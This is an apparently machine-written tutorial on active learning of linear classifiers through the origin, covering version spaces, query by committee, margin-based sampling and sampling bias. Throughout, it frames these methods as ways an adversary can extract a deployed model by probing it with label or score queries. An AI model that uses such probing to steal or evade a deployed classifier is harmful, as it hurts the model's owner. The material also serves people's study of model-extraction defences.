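# Active learning of linear classifiers through the origin, and what it lets an adversary learn by probing a deployed model

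## Linear classifiers, label queries and what counts as a good approximation

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner, usually a program, chooses the examples whose labels it will see. A label is the class of an example, such as spam or not spam, fraudulent or honest. Labels tend to cost money because a person has to read the message or a laboratory has to run the test, while unlabelled examples are often nearly free. Theorists therefore study how few labels a learner needs if it chooses its examples well. This number also matters for security, because a company that sells predictions from a secret model will label almost any input a customer sends, and a customer who chooses inputs carefully may be able to work out how the model classifies them.

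Theorists understand this problem best for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

### One direction on a sphere

A linear classifier works on examples described by d numbers, the features, so that each example is a point x in d-dimensional space. In a spam filter, each feature might record how much more or less often than average a certain word occurs in a message. The classifier multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products to get the sum w·x, and outputs the sign of that sum: plus for spam, say, and minus for everything else. The points where the sum is exactly zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. A point whose features are all zero always has a sum of zero, so the boundary runs through the origin. Such a rule is a homogeneous linear classifier, or homogeneous halfspace. (Some classifiers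 compare the sum with a number other than zero. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, showed that this offset can wipe out the advantage of choosing one's examples.)

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the sum, so the length of w doesn't affect the labels. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) follows the usual convention of setting this length to 1. The classifier is then determined by the direction of w, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the positive side. Learning the classifier therefore means finding one point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.

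No finite number of labels will locate that point exactly, so the learner needs a measure of how far its estimate v is from the true vector w. The usual measure is the error, which is the share of new examples that the two classifiers label differently. In general, this share depends on where the examples fall. If they fall uniformly over the sphere, it depends only on the angle θ between w and v, and a short geometric argument gives its value.

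Take the plane that contains both vectors. The sums w·x and v·x ignore any part of x perpendicular to this plane, so both labels depend only on the shadow that x casts on it. Uniform data favour no direction, and the shadow is equally likely to point anywhere round the circle. Within the plane each classifier's boundary is a line through the origin at right angles to its vector, so the two lines cross at the same angle θ as the vectors do. They cut the plane into four wedges. The classifiers disagree in two opposite wedges of angle θ each and agree everywhere else. The region of disagreement thus takes up 2θ of the full 2π, and

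error(v) = θ/π = arccos(w·v)/π,

which is the form that Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009), in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, use. An estimate at right angles to the truth has an error of one half, no better than a coin toss. An estimate 1.8 degrees off has an error of 1%, and one 0.18 degrees off has an error of 0.1%.

The length of x doesn't affect the sign of the sum either, so the formula also holds for a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. The exact formula can fail for less symmetric distributions, but a weaker bound holds for the ones Balcan and Long consider. These are log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution over any convex body, shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and equal spread in all directions. For these, the error is at least a fixed constant times the angle, so a classifier with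 a small error must point in nearly the right direction. An arbitrary distribution gives no such guarantee, because if no example falls inside the two wedges of disagreement, v makes no mistakes however wide the wedges are.

### The PAC standard and the cost of random labels

The standard guarantee for a learner that sees a random sample is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier with error at most ε. The δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, defines the sample complexity as the smallest number of random labelled examples with which some learner can meet this standard for every target classifier in the class and every distribution of the data. The label complexity of an active learner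 is the number of labels it must request to meet the same standard, although the theorems that guarantee large savings usually assume a particular distribution or family of distributions.

Most of these theorems also assume the realizable case, in which some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. This is a strong assumption for human labels, since people disagree and make mistakes, but it can hold exactly for a deployed model. If the model is a homogeneous linear classifier and returns its own output faithfully, the model itself is a perfect classifier in the class. The assumption considerably reduces the number of labels needed. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* recounts that without it, a learner given labels for randomly drawn points needs roughly d/ε² of them to come within ε of the best available classifier's error rate.

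In the realizable case the cost of random labels, also called the passive cost, is of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

or about d/ε when δ is not extremely small. The 1/ε comes from waste. Suppose the current estimate has an error of ε. Only a share ε of random points then falls in the wedges where the estimate is wrong, and every label outside those wedges merely confirms what the learner would have predicted anyway. On average it takes 1/ε labels to turn up a single mistake, and the better the estimate gets, the longer the wait.

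Theorists took decades to settle this formula. The classic analysis covers any learner that outputs a classifier consistent with its sample, but its bound multiplies the d term by an extra factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke removed that factor for every class of finite complexity by taking a majority vote over many classifiers, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the sample. The resulting classifier need not belong to the class. In its summary of the theory, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) states that learners that must output a member of the class cannot avoid the factor in general. They can avoid it for homogeneous linear classifiers on log-concave data. Balcan and Long proved that any classifier in the class suffices there if it agrees with a number of random examples of the order given above, and they proved a matching lower bound.

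Active learning reduces the number of labels needed from about d/ε to about d·log(1/ε). With d = 100 features and a permitted error of ε = 0.001, d/ε is 100,000, while d·log₂(1/ε) is about 1,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show the scale of the saving but don't predict how many labels a particular method will need.

### A threshold on a line

The saving is easiest to see when there is only one number to find. Suppose the examples are points on a line, and points are negative below some unknown threshold and positive at or above it.

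A passive learner can set its threshold at the smallest point it has seen with a positive label. It then errs on the stretch between the true threshold and that point. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the m random points fell in the stretch of probability ε just above the true threshold, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.001, this probability drops to 5% at m = 2,995, so about 3,000 random labels give an error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. A better choice of threshold reduces the number of labels needed on some distributions, but not on all of them. Hanneke cites a lower bound of ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) labels for any learner that must work on every distribution, which is 2,993 for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

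An active learner can use binary search, starting with the label of the median point. If the label is positive, the threshold lies at or below the median and the learner asks next about the 25th percentile; if negative, it asks about the 75th. Each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie. This interval is a simple instance of a version space, the set of classifiers consistent with every label seen so far. After ten answers it holds 1/1,024 of the probability, which is below 0.001. This assumes that the learner knows the percentiles. If it doesn't, it can draw 2,995 unlabelled points, sort them and search among them, which takes at most 12 labels. It needs as many points as before, but far fewer labels. Dasgupta gives a larger example, in which about 20 chosen labels do the job of a million random ones.

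Learning a movable threshold on a line is the same problem as learning a homogeneous classifier in the plane, although the threshold is not quite a homogeneous classifier itself, since it need not sit at zero. In the plane, the boundary is a line through the origin, so it crosses the upper half of the unit circle once, and the label changes there. Points on the lower half add no information because each has the opposite label to the point directly across from it. One label at an end of the upper half shows which sign comes first, and binary search then locates the boundary's angle. Ten further labels narrow the angle to a range of π/1,024, which brings the error below 0.001 on uniform data. With more than two features, the points no longer have a single ordering to search along, and it is harder to show that something like halving still happens.

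### Who can ask about what

Binary search needs a point near the middle of the remaining interval. Whether the learner can get one depends on its access to examples, and the literature distinguishes three kinds of access.

In selective sampling, examples arrive one at a time from some distribution. For each one, the learner decides whether to ask for the label, using only what it has seen so far. In Balcan and Long's formulation, it never revises that decision. An adversary might be a shop that receives real card payments and chooses which to run through a fraud-checking service.

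In pool-based active learning, the learner has a fixed collection of unlabelled examples and can request labels only for those. It can compare all of them before choosing which one to query. A spammer with an archive of genuine emails and access to a spam filter is in this position.

Query synthesis removes that limit. The learner can construct any point, including one that would never occur in practice, and ask for its label. Human labellers may be unable to classify such points. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a program composed images of handwritten characters for people to classify, and many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol. A linear classifier does not have this problem, because it can compute w·x for any x. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between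 Active Learning and Model Extraction*, consider query synthesis the best description of an attack on a prediction service, because the attacker can make up inputs and needs no prior knowledge of the data. This is most plausible when the service accepts a plain list of feature values, whereas an adversary who has to submit a whole email must first write one that has the desired features.

A learner that makes up its own points may have no distribution over which to average its mistakes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore measure its success by the geometric error, the straight-line distance ‖w − v‖ between the two unit vectors. This distance equals 2·sin(θ/2), which for small angles is approximately the angle in radians. An estimate 1.8 degrees off has a geometric error of 0.031, which corresponds to the 1% error found above for uniform data.

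Access also differs in what the model returns. Under label-only access the adversary learns only the class, which is one bit for each probe query (a label query sent to a deployed model to find out how it decides). Many services have returned more. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supplied a confidence score with their binary classifications. Scores make the adversary's task easier. If a service returned the sum w·x itself, an adversary could send the d points that have one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, read one weight from each reply, and have the entire classifier after d queries. With labels alone the adversary needs d·log(1/ε) queries, so by this estimate withholding the score multiplies the number of queries by only about log(1/ε), which is around ten at an error of 0.001.

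Papers use these terms inconsistently. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2011), in *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, mention that selective sampling is sometimes called uncertainty sampling, and Settles notes that some authors use "selective sampling" to refer to sampling from a pool. It is more useful to distinguish the terms. Selective sampling is a form of access in which examples arrive in a stream. Uncertainty sampling is a rule for querying points where the current classifier's prediction is least certain, and a learner can apply it to a stream, a pool or points it constructs itself.

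### Origins

In the early theory, learners could ask about any item they chose. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied several kinds of query, including the membership query, or label query, which asks whether a given item belongs to an unknown concept. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (Cohn, Atlas, Ladner and others, 1989) tied queries to real data, describing a learner that requests examples only from the region where it could still be wrong. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) gave a fuller account. In the same year, Lewis and Gale introduced uncertainty sampling from a pool for text classification. Freund and colleagues (1997) proved that about d·log(1/ε) labels suffice for homogeneous linear classifiers on uniform data, but their method required heavy computation. Dasgupta and colleagues later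 matched that label count with a much simpler method. In security research, Lowd and Meek (2005) analysed how an adversary could probe a classifier to evade it, and Tramèr and colleagues (2016) recovered the parameters of models behind commercial prediction services, mostly using confidence scores. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) connected the two lines of work by treating model theft as an active learning problem and using query-synthesis algorithms as attacks that needed only labels.

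## What one label rules out: the version space and the region of disagreement

With two features, binary search works because each label rules out half of the remaining directions. A label still rules out some directions when there are more features, and the number of labels a learner needs depends on what fraction each one rules out.

Suppose a point x has the label plus. Then w·x is positive, so the angle between w and x is less than 90 degrees. The plane through the origin perpendicular to x splits the sphere of possible classifiers in half, just as a classifier's plane splits the points, and w must lie in the half on the same side as x. A minus label would put w in the other half.

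Suppose the true direction w is at 50° on a circle, but the learner doesn't know this. A query at 0° returns plus, so w lies between −90° and 90°. A query at 90° also returns plus, which leaves the directions from 0° to 90°. A third query at −45° returns minus. A plus would have put w within 90° of −45°, that is, between −135° and 45°, so the minus leaves the arc from 45° to 90° as the version space.

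The arc also determines which labels are still in doubt. A classifier pointing at 45° has its boundary at 135° and −45°, and one pointing at 90° has it at 180° and 0°, so the surviving classifiers disagree only about points between 135° and 180° and between −45° and 0°. These two arcs make up the region of disagreement, the set of points on which at least two classifiers in the version space differ. They cover a quarter of the circle. A query at 60° would rule out no classifiers, because every survivor labels that point plus, while a query at 157.5° would cut the version space in half.

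On a sphere in many dimensions, the version space is a patch bounded by planes. A new label adds a plane that can pass through the middle of the patch or cut off only a corner, and much of the theory concerns how to avoid requesting labels that cut off only a corner.

### Asking only where the survivors disagree

The algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner is the simplest way to use the version space. It handles a stream of unlabelled points as follows:

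1. Take the next point x.
2. Look for a classifier that fits all the labels so far and labels x plus, then for one that fits them and labels x minus.
3. If both exist, x lies in the disagreement region. Request its label and discard every classifier that got it wrong.
4. If only one exists, record the label it gives and don't ask.
5. After n points, output any surviving classifier.

For linear classifiers, step 2 amounts to two linear programs, so the learner never has to describe the disagreement region explicitly. Cohn and colleagues noted that the exact region can be awkward to represent for other classes, even rectangles in the plane, and they suggested approximating it. An approximation that is too large wastes some labels, while one that is too small may leave out points whose labels the learner needs. They also warned against relying on a single classifier's uncertainty to choose queries.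 In one of their examples, a neural network's first random sample had missed one of two separate positive areas. The network was confident but wrong about that area, so ten rounds of queries where its output was uncertain did not reveal the mistake.

The labels recorded in step 4 are always correct, because the true classifier w is a survivor and all survivors agree on those points. After n points, the learner therefore has n correctly labelled random examples but has requested only some of the labels. It never needs more labels than a passive learner that outputs any consistent classifier. A survivor can be wrong only where it disagrees with w, so its error is at most the size of the disagreement region. In the example on the circle, every survivor has an error of at most 25%.

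Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning* that all of this requires some classifier in the class to make no mistakes. A single wrong label permanently removes w from the version space. The algorithm does not detect the error, because it requests a label only when either answer would fit some remaining classifier, so it always finishes with a classifier that fits every label it has recorded. This problem does not arise when the labels are the unaltered outputs of a deployed linear model.

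### The fewest labels any method could need

A counting argument gives a minimum number of labels that the learner needs, however it chooses its points. The argument assumes uniform data and uses the largest possible set of directions in which any two differ by an error of more than 2ε, which is an angle of more than 2πε. No estimate can be within ε of two of these directions, so the learner must be able to produce a different estimate for each.

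Caps of angular radius 2πε centered on these directions must together cover the sphere, since otherwise an uncovered direction could be added to the set. Each cap covers a share of at most (2πε)^(d−1), so there are at least (1/(2πε))^(d−1) directions, or (1/ε)^(d−1) leaving out constants.

Each label has only two possible values. With q labels there are at most 2^q sequences of answers, and so at most 2^q estimates at which the learner can arrive, even if it chooses each query in the light of the previous answers. Therefore

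q ≥ (d − 1)·log₂(1/(2πε)).

For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 725 labels. Allowing the learner to fail 5% of the time lowers the figure by less than one label. Dasgupta and colleagues cite this kind of argument, based on counting the caps that fit on the sphere, to show that every method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels. The argument holds wherever the points come from, so it also covers a learner that constructs its own. It assumes that each reply carries only one bit, so it doesn't apply to a service that returns confidence scores.

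A learner comes close to this minimum only if the remaining classifiers split almost evenly on nearly every query, so that each label rules out about half of them. The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm requests a label whenever the remaining classifiers disagree at all, even if nearly all of them predict the same label.

### What it costs to query the whole disagreement region

Suppose the survivors are all the classifiers with an error of at most r. Since they make their mistakes in different places, their disagreement region covers more than a share r of the points. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how much more. It is the largest value, over all r above zero, of

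(share of points in the disagreement region) / r.

The disagreement coefficient is 2 on the circle and grows with √d in d dimensions. On uniform data, the surviving classifiers, those with error at most r, are the directions within an angle πr of w. Some of them disagree about a point x when |w·x| is less than sin(πr), which is about πr for small r. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate, and likewise w·x, is only about 1/√d in size. Most points therefore lie close to any given boundary when d is large, and a band of half-width πr holds a share of roughly r·√d. Dasgupta and colleagues prove bounds for such bands that put the coefficient between π√d/4 and π√d. With d = 100 and r = 0.001, the disagreement region holds about 2.5% of the points, which is 25 times the largest error among the surviving classifiers.

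This ratio determines how many labels the algorithm needs. To halve the disagreement region, the algorithm has to roughly halve r. Within the region, a classifier with error r is wrong about only one point in every √d or so, so labelling random points there is a passive learning problem with a permitted error of about 1/√d. Passive learning takes about d divided by the permitted error, so each halving takes about d·√d = d^1.5 labels. The region has to halve about log(1/ε) times, so the total is about d^1.5·log(1/ε), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, this is around 10,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for random labelling and 1,000 for d·log₂(1/ε). Querying only a narrower band around the current boundary removes the extra √d.

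### Cutting the version space in half

A more direct approach is greedy halving, which Tong and Koller proposed. From a pool of unlabelled points, the learner queries the one whose plane splits the version space into the two most nearly equal volumes. Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces*, call this approach "aggressive" and the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner approach "mellow". Computing the volumes exactly is intractable in high dimensions, so their algorithm, ALuMA, estimates them by random sampling.

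Gonen and colleagues' guarantee compares ALuMA with the best possible learner on the same pool. No absolute guarantee is possible, because on some pools every learner has to query every point. They assume that every pool point, scaled to length 1, lies at least a margin γ from the true classifier's boundary. The classifiers that label the whole pool correctly then fill at least a fraction γ^d of the original volume. Once the version space has shrunk to less than twice the volume of these classifiers, they make up more than half of it, so a majority vote labels every pool point correctly. From this, Gonen and colleagues derive that ALuMA needs at most on the order of d·log(1/γ) times as many labels as the best learner.

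That bound is loose. On uniform data, the number of labels the best learner needs already grows in proportion to d, so the bound allows growth in proportion to d². The case for greedy halving rests more on a direct comparison, in which Gonen and colleagues prove that the mellow approach needs exponentially more labels than the greedy one on some pools.

The majority-vote argument works because the pool is finite and its correct labelling takes up at least a known volume. Without such a minimum, a learner can keep halving the volume while hardly reducing its error. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) gives an example with two unknown thresholds, each between 0 and 1. Half of the points test one threshold and half test the other. The version space starts as a square and remains a rectangle, and the expected error of a classifier picked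 at random from it is one sixth of the sum of the two sides. Ten halvings that all cut the same side leave a rectangle measuring 1 by 1/1,024, with an expected error of about 17%. Ten halvings divided equally between the sides leave a square of side 1/32, which has the same volume but an expected error of about 1%.

A version space on the sphere can become a sliver in the same way. A patch 40 degrees long and a thousandth of a degree wide has almost no area, yet the classifiers at its two ends disagree on about 22% of uniformly distributed points. The lecture slides *Active Learning* therefore recommend reducing the diameter of the version space, which is the largest share of points on which any two classifiers in it disagree. Unlike volume, this diameter also depends on where the data fall.

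### Query by committee

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, takes the data into account without measuring either quantity. For each point in the stream, the learner picks two classifiers at random from the version space. If they disagree on the label, the learner requests it and removes every classifier in the version space that got it wrong. Otherwise it skips the point.

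This rule favours even cuts. If a point divides the version space into shares F and 1 − F, two classifiers drawn at random from the version space disagree about it with probability 2F(1 − F), which is 50% for an even split and about 2% for a split of 99 to 1. The rule also avoids the long rectangle, because once one threshold is known to within 1/1,024, the two classifiers almost never disagree about it, and nearly all the queries concern the other threshold.

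The learner can also use the rule to decide when to stop. Freund and colleagues assume that the true classifier w was drawn at random, so given the labels seen so far, w is another random member of the version space. The chance that two random members disagree about a new point then equals the expected error of one of them, so a long run without disagreement indicates a small error. In their version, a learner that has requested 1,000 labels, with a target error of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, stops after skipping about 18,000 points in a row.

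The proof that the algorithm stops soon enough compares the information each query supplies with the total information in the labels. A label supplies one bit if it splits the version space evenly and less if the split is lopsided. Linear classifiers can label m points in only about (m/d)^d ways, up to constants, so the labels of m random points contain at most about d·log₂(m/d) bits. If each query supplies at least g bits on average, the learner can make at most about (d/g)·log₂(m/d) queries among the first m points. The gaps between queries must therefore keep growing until one is long enough to stop the algorithm. This happens after roughly d/ε points, so the learner needs about d·log(1/ε) labels when g is constant. This is usually written Õ(d·log(1/ε)), where the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors.

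The hard part is to show that g doesn't shrink to zero as d grows. Freund and colleagues prove that it stays above 0.672 bits in every dimension for a related problem, in which each query cuts a ball-shaped set of classifiers with a plane at a random distance from the centre. They then extend the result to homogeneous linear classifiers by projecting a patch of the sphere onto a flat surface. The proof assumes that every label is correct, that the data and the true direction both come from nearly uniform distributions, and that the learner knows the distribution of the true direction to within a constant factor.

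The projection distorts the patch, which weakens the guarantee. The proof requires every remaining direction to have a cosine of more than some α with a central one, a condition the paper calls "annoying", and the bound on g shrinks by a factor of α^(5d). For d = 100, keeping even a third of the 0.672 bits requires the remaining directions to lie within about 3.8 degrees of the centre. The learner can achieve this by labelling random points, which takes about 4,700 labels by the d/ε estimate. This number doesn't grow as the final target ε shrinks, so d·log(1/ε) correctly describes the labels needed for further accuracy. At an error of 0.001, though, the preliminary phase alone takes several times the 1,000 labels that the formula suggests for the whole task.

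Experiments suggest that the proof is pessimistic here. In *Query By Committee Made Real*, Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby ran a version of the algorithm without a preliminary phase on simulated Gaussian data. In 15 dimensions, its error was about 0.7% after 120 labels. A support vector machine, a standard method of fitting a linear classifier, had an error of about 6% after being given labels for 120 randomly chosen points. According to the curves they fitted, the algorithm's error halved with about every 6 labels in 5 dimensions, every 20 in 15 dimensions and every 67 in 45 dimensions. The error therefore fell exponentially, although the number of labels per halving rose somewhat faster than d over this range.

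The main drawback of query by committee is the computation it requires. To pick a random member of the version space, a program could draw directions from the whole sphere until one fits all the labels, but the version space shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, so the search time grows exponentially. *Query by committee, linear separation and random walks* shows how to replace this search with sampling from a convex body, for which faster methods exist. One of them, hit-and-run, starts at a point inside the body, then repeatedly chooses a random direction and jumps to a random point on the line through the body in that direction. After enough jumps, the position is close to uniformly random. The proofs require on the order of d³ jumps, with very large constants, but Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues found that a few hundred to a few thousand were enough in practice.

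They also reduced the dimension of the space to sample from. The committee's votes on a point x depend only on the part of the version space that lies in the subspace spanned by x and the points already labelled. They proved that, when the prior is uniform, sampling from this slice gives exactly the same probabilities as sampling from the whole version space. After k labels the slice has at most k + 1 dimensions, however many features there are. This greatly reduces the dimension for images with 5,100 pixels and fewer than 200 labels, but doesn't reduce it for a classifier with 100 features once the learner has asked for 100 labels. The learner also has to store every labelled point, and as Dasgupta and colleagues note, each update takes longer than the one before.

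## Uncertainty sampling: querying close to the current boundary

Query by committee is slow because it has to draw random classifiers from the version space. Uncertainty sampling needs only one classifier at a time. The learner labels a few random points, the seed set, and fits a classifier v to them. It then queries the unlabelled point where v's prediction is least certain. For a linear classifier, this is the point closest to the boundary, with the smallest |v·x|. The learner refits v with the new label included and repeats until its budget runs out.

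*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) quotes a result from Lewis and Gale's original paper on this rule. In six of ten text categories, a classifier trained on 999 examples chosen by the rule had a higher average F-score (a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms) than one trained on all 319,463 examples.

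Tong and Koller derived the same rule by considering the version space. Querying a point near v's boundary adds a plane that passes close to v on the sphere of classifiers, so if v is near the middle of the version space, the plane cuts that space roughly in half. A support vector machine tends to supply such a v. When all the points have the same length, its weight vector is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. The rule is thus a substitute for greedy halving that takes less computation, although the centre of the largest ball can be far from the middle of a lopsided version space.

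The results of uncertainty sampling vary widely between datasets. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) cites studies in which the rule needed a half, a third or a fifth as many labels as random sampling, and others in which it gave no gain or did worse. Theorists had to change the rule slightly and make assumptions about the data to prove that a large saving is guaranteed.

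### A version with a proof

Balcan, Broder and Zhang (2007), in *Margin Based Active Learning*, analysed an algorithm that queries random points near the boundary instead of always taking the nearest one. It works in rounds:

1. Label m₁ random points and find a classifier ŵ₁ that fits them all.
2. In round k, draw new points and discard any whose distance from the current boundary, |ŵₖ·x|, is at least a cut-off bₖ.
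3. Request labels for the points that remain, until there are mₖ₊₁ of them.
4. Find a classifier ŵₖ₊₁ that fits every label so far, including those from earlier rounds. Go back to step 2 with a smaller cut-off.
5. After about log₂(1/ε) rounds, output the latest classifier.

The points that survive step 2 form a strip called the margin band. Because the learner labels points from the band in the order they arrive, the labelled points are a random sample of the band, and ordinary PAC theory applies inside it. The plain rule of querying the points nearest the boundary is hard to analyse mainly because those points are not a random sample of any region.

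The proof shows by induction that the error bound halves in each round. Suppose that after round k, every classifier that fits the labels has error at most 1/2^k. On uniform data, this puts all of them within an angle of π/2^k of the true classifier w. If a classifier u also fits the labels from the next round, then u and ŵₖ are both within π/2^k of w, so they are within π/2^(k−1) of each other.

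Some of u's mistakes may fall outside the band, where the learner has requested no new labels. The old labels still limit these mistakes, because they keep u at a small angle to ŵₖ, and the learner can choose bₖ so that few or none of them remain. Inside the band, about d/η random labels are enough to bring u's error rate there down to η. The total error is then at most

(share of points that u gets wrong outside the band) + η × (share of points inside the band),

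and the induction goes through if this sum is at most 1/2^(k+1). A band that holds many points requires a small η, and therefore many labels.

### Wide and narrow bands

The paper's Theorem 1 uses the cut-off bₖ = π/2^(k−1), which leaves no mistakes outside the band. If x has length 1, turning a classifier by an angle α changes its sum w·x by at most α. A point whose sum under ŵₖ is larger than π/2^(k−1) therefore gets the same label from ŵₖ, u and w.

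A band this safe requires many labels when the number of features, d, is large. It contains roughly a √d/2^k fraction of the points, as the disagreement region does, so the learner again needs about d^1.5·log(1/ε) labels.

Theorem 2 makes the band narrower by a factor of almost √d:

bₖ = (π/2^(k−1)) · √(5 + ln(1 + k)) / √d.

The square root in the numerator grows slowly, from 2.4 in the first round to 2.8 in the twentieth. This band holds a fraction of the points on the order of 1/2^k, about the same as the error, so the error rate inside the band only needs to be below some fixed constant. Each round then takes about d labels, and the total is Õ(d·log(1/ε)).

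Only a few mistakes fall outside the narrow band. Suppose the current estimate v is at a small angle θ to w. For v to mislabel a point at distance a from its boundary, the point must have a component of at least about a/θ in the direction v would have to turn to reach w. Uniform points usually have a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, so mistakes at distances much greater than θ/√d are rare.

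Suppose there are d = 100 features and v has an error of 1%, so that θ = 0.01π = 0.0314. We treat v·x as a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The table compares random labelling with bands of half-width θ and 2θ/√d.

| Points queried | Share of all points | Share of v's mistakes | Labels per mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Distance up to 0.0314 | 25% | 100% | 25 |
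| Distance up to 0.0063 | 5% | 98% | 5 |

The narrow band misses 2% of the mistakes but contains only a fifth of the points in the wide one. When the error falls to 0.1%, both bands become a tenth as wide and hold about a tenth as many points. The learner therefore still finds a mistake every 25 labels in the wide band and every 5 in the narrow one, compared with every 1,000 under random labelling. The advantage of the narrow band also grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features and an error of 1%, the wide band contains nearly every point and is hardly better than random labelling, while the narrow band still yields a mistake every 5 labels.

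The theorems need wider bands than those in the table because the bands must account for the angle between ŵₖ and the next classifier as well as the angle between ŵₖ and w. In round seven, when the guaranteed error is 0.8%, the cut-offs in Theorems 1 and 2 are 0.049 and 0.013, and the bands hold about 38% and 10% of the points, respectively. With 100 features, the guaranteed improvement is therefore closer to a factor of four than to √d = 10.

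### Beyond uniform data

Real data are seldom uniform over a sphere. Balcan and Long proved that the same algorithm works on any log-concave distribution with mean zero and a spread of 1 in every direction. In these units w·x is typically about 1 instead of 1/√d, so their cut-off, bₖ = C₁/2^k, is the narrow one even though √d doesn't appear in it. The number of labels the learner needs is of the order of

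(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε).

For d = 100, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the three terms in the bracket are 100, 3.0 and 1.9 with natural logarithms, so the number of features makes up almost all of the sum. On uniform data, this bound is better than the 2007 one by a factor of log log(1/ε). Balcan and Long also proved that any method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels on these distributions. They show that suitable constants exist but don't give their values, so we can't use the theorem to work out whether a particular task needs 1,000 labels or 50,000.

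The proof rests on a geometric fact about two classifiers u and v separated by a small angle α. However small a constant c₁ one chooses, there is another constant c₂ for which

P(u and v disagree about x, and |v·x| ≥ c₂α) ≤ c₁α.

The probability that u and v disagree is at least a fixed constant times α, so this means that nearly all of their disagreement lies within a distance c₂α of v's boundary. For Gaussian data with c₂ = 2, about 2% of the disagreement lies farther away, as in the last row of the table.

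We can see why by projecting the data onto the plane that contains u and v, as in the earlier error calculation. The classifiers disagree on two thin wedges of angle α. Inside a wedge, a point at distance r from the origin is at most rα from v's boundary, so a point that is at least c₂α from the boundary must be at least c₂ from the origin. The projection of a log-concave distribution is also log-concave, and its density falls off exponentially with distance. The part of the wedges beyond distance c₂ therefore holds a share of the points equal to α times a number that shrinks towards zero as c₂ grows. The argument uses only two dimensions, so the constants don't depend on d.

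The learner can find each classifier by linear programming. It needs only about d/ε unlabelled points, as many as a passive learner would have to label. The result also holds for some nearly log-concave distributions, such as a mixture of two log-concave clusters with nearby centres. It does not cover clusters that are far apart, or features that take only a few values, such as whether a word appears in an email.

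### Sampling bias

The plain rule can fail badly on data of this kind, even when every label is correct. Suppose the data has three features, with nine tenths of the points spread evenly around the circle (cos φ, sin φ, 0) and the rest in a tight cluster at (0.6, 0, 0.8). The true classifier is w = (1, 0, −1)/√2. It labels points on the circle by the sign of their first feature and labels the cluster minus because 0.6 − 0.8 is negative.

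A seed set of ten random points contains nothing from the cluster 35% of the time. When this happens, the third feature is zero in every labelled example, so standard fitting methods leave the third weight at zero, and v ends up close to (1, 0, 0). This classifier labels the circle correctly but mislabels the cluster as plus, at a distance of 0.6 from the boundary. About 41% of the points on the circle are closer than that. In a pool of 10,000 points, the learner would therefore query around 3,700 points on the circle before it reached the cluster, and its error would stay at about 10% until then. With a larger pool, it would need even more queries to reach the cluster.

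This problem is called sampling bias. The labelled points no longer represent the data, and the learner's choice of queries keeps them unrepresentative. The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm would avoid it here. Classifiers with different third weights disagree about the cluster, so it would query the first cluster point it received. Uncertainty sampling uses only v and doesn't track which weights the labels leave undetermined.

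The example satisfies the realizable assumption, so that assumption alone isn't enough to make the plain rule efficient. The points near v's boundary all have a third feature of zero, so their labels don't depend on the third weight, and v stays 45 degrees away from w however many of them the learner queries. On log-concave data with equal spread in all directions, the points near any boundary vary in every direction along it, so their labels constrain all the weights.

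When no linear classifier fits all the data, uncertainty sampling can settle permanently on a poor one. Mussmann and Liang generated two-dimensional points from four Gaussian clusters, two for each class, arranged so that any straight line misclassifies at least one cluster. Four lines are locally best, with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Uncertainty sampling started from two labeled points, one from each class, and different starting points led it to each of the four error rates. Random sampling reached about 20%. The two starting points therefore determined whether uncertainty sampling did better or much worse than random sampling, and further labels did not change the outcome.

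### Descending the error rate

Mussmann and Liang also offer a theory that explains both outcomes. Turning the boundary slightly changes the predicted labels of only the points right next to it. Whether the turn raises or lowers the error rate therefore depends only on those points, which are the points uncertainty sampling labels.

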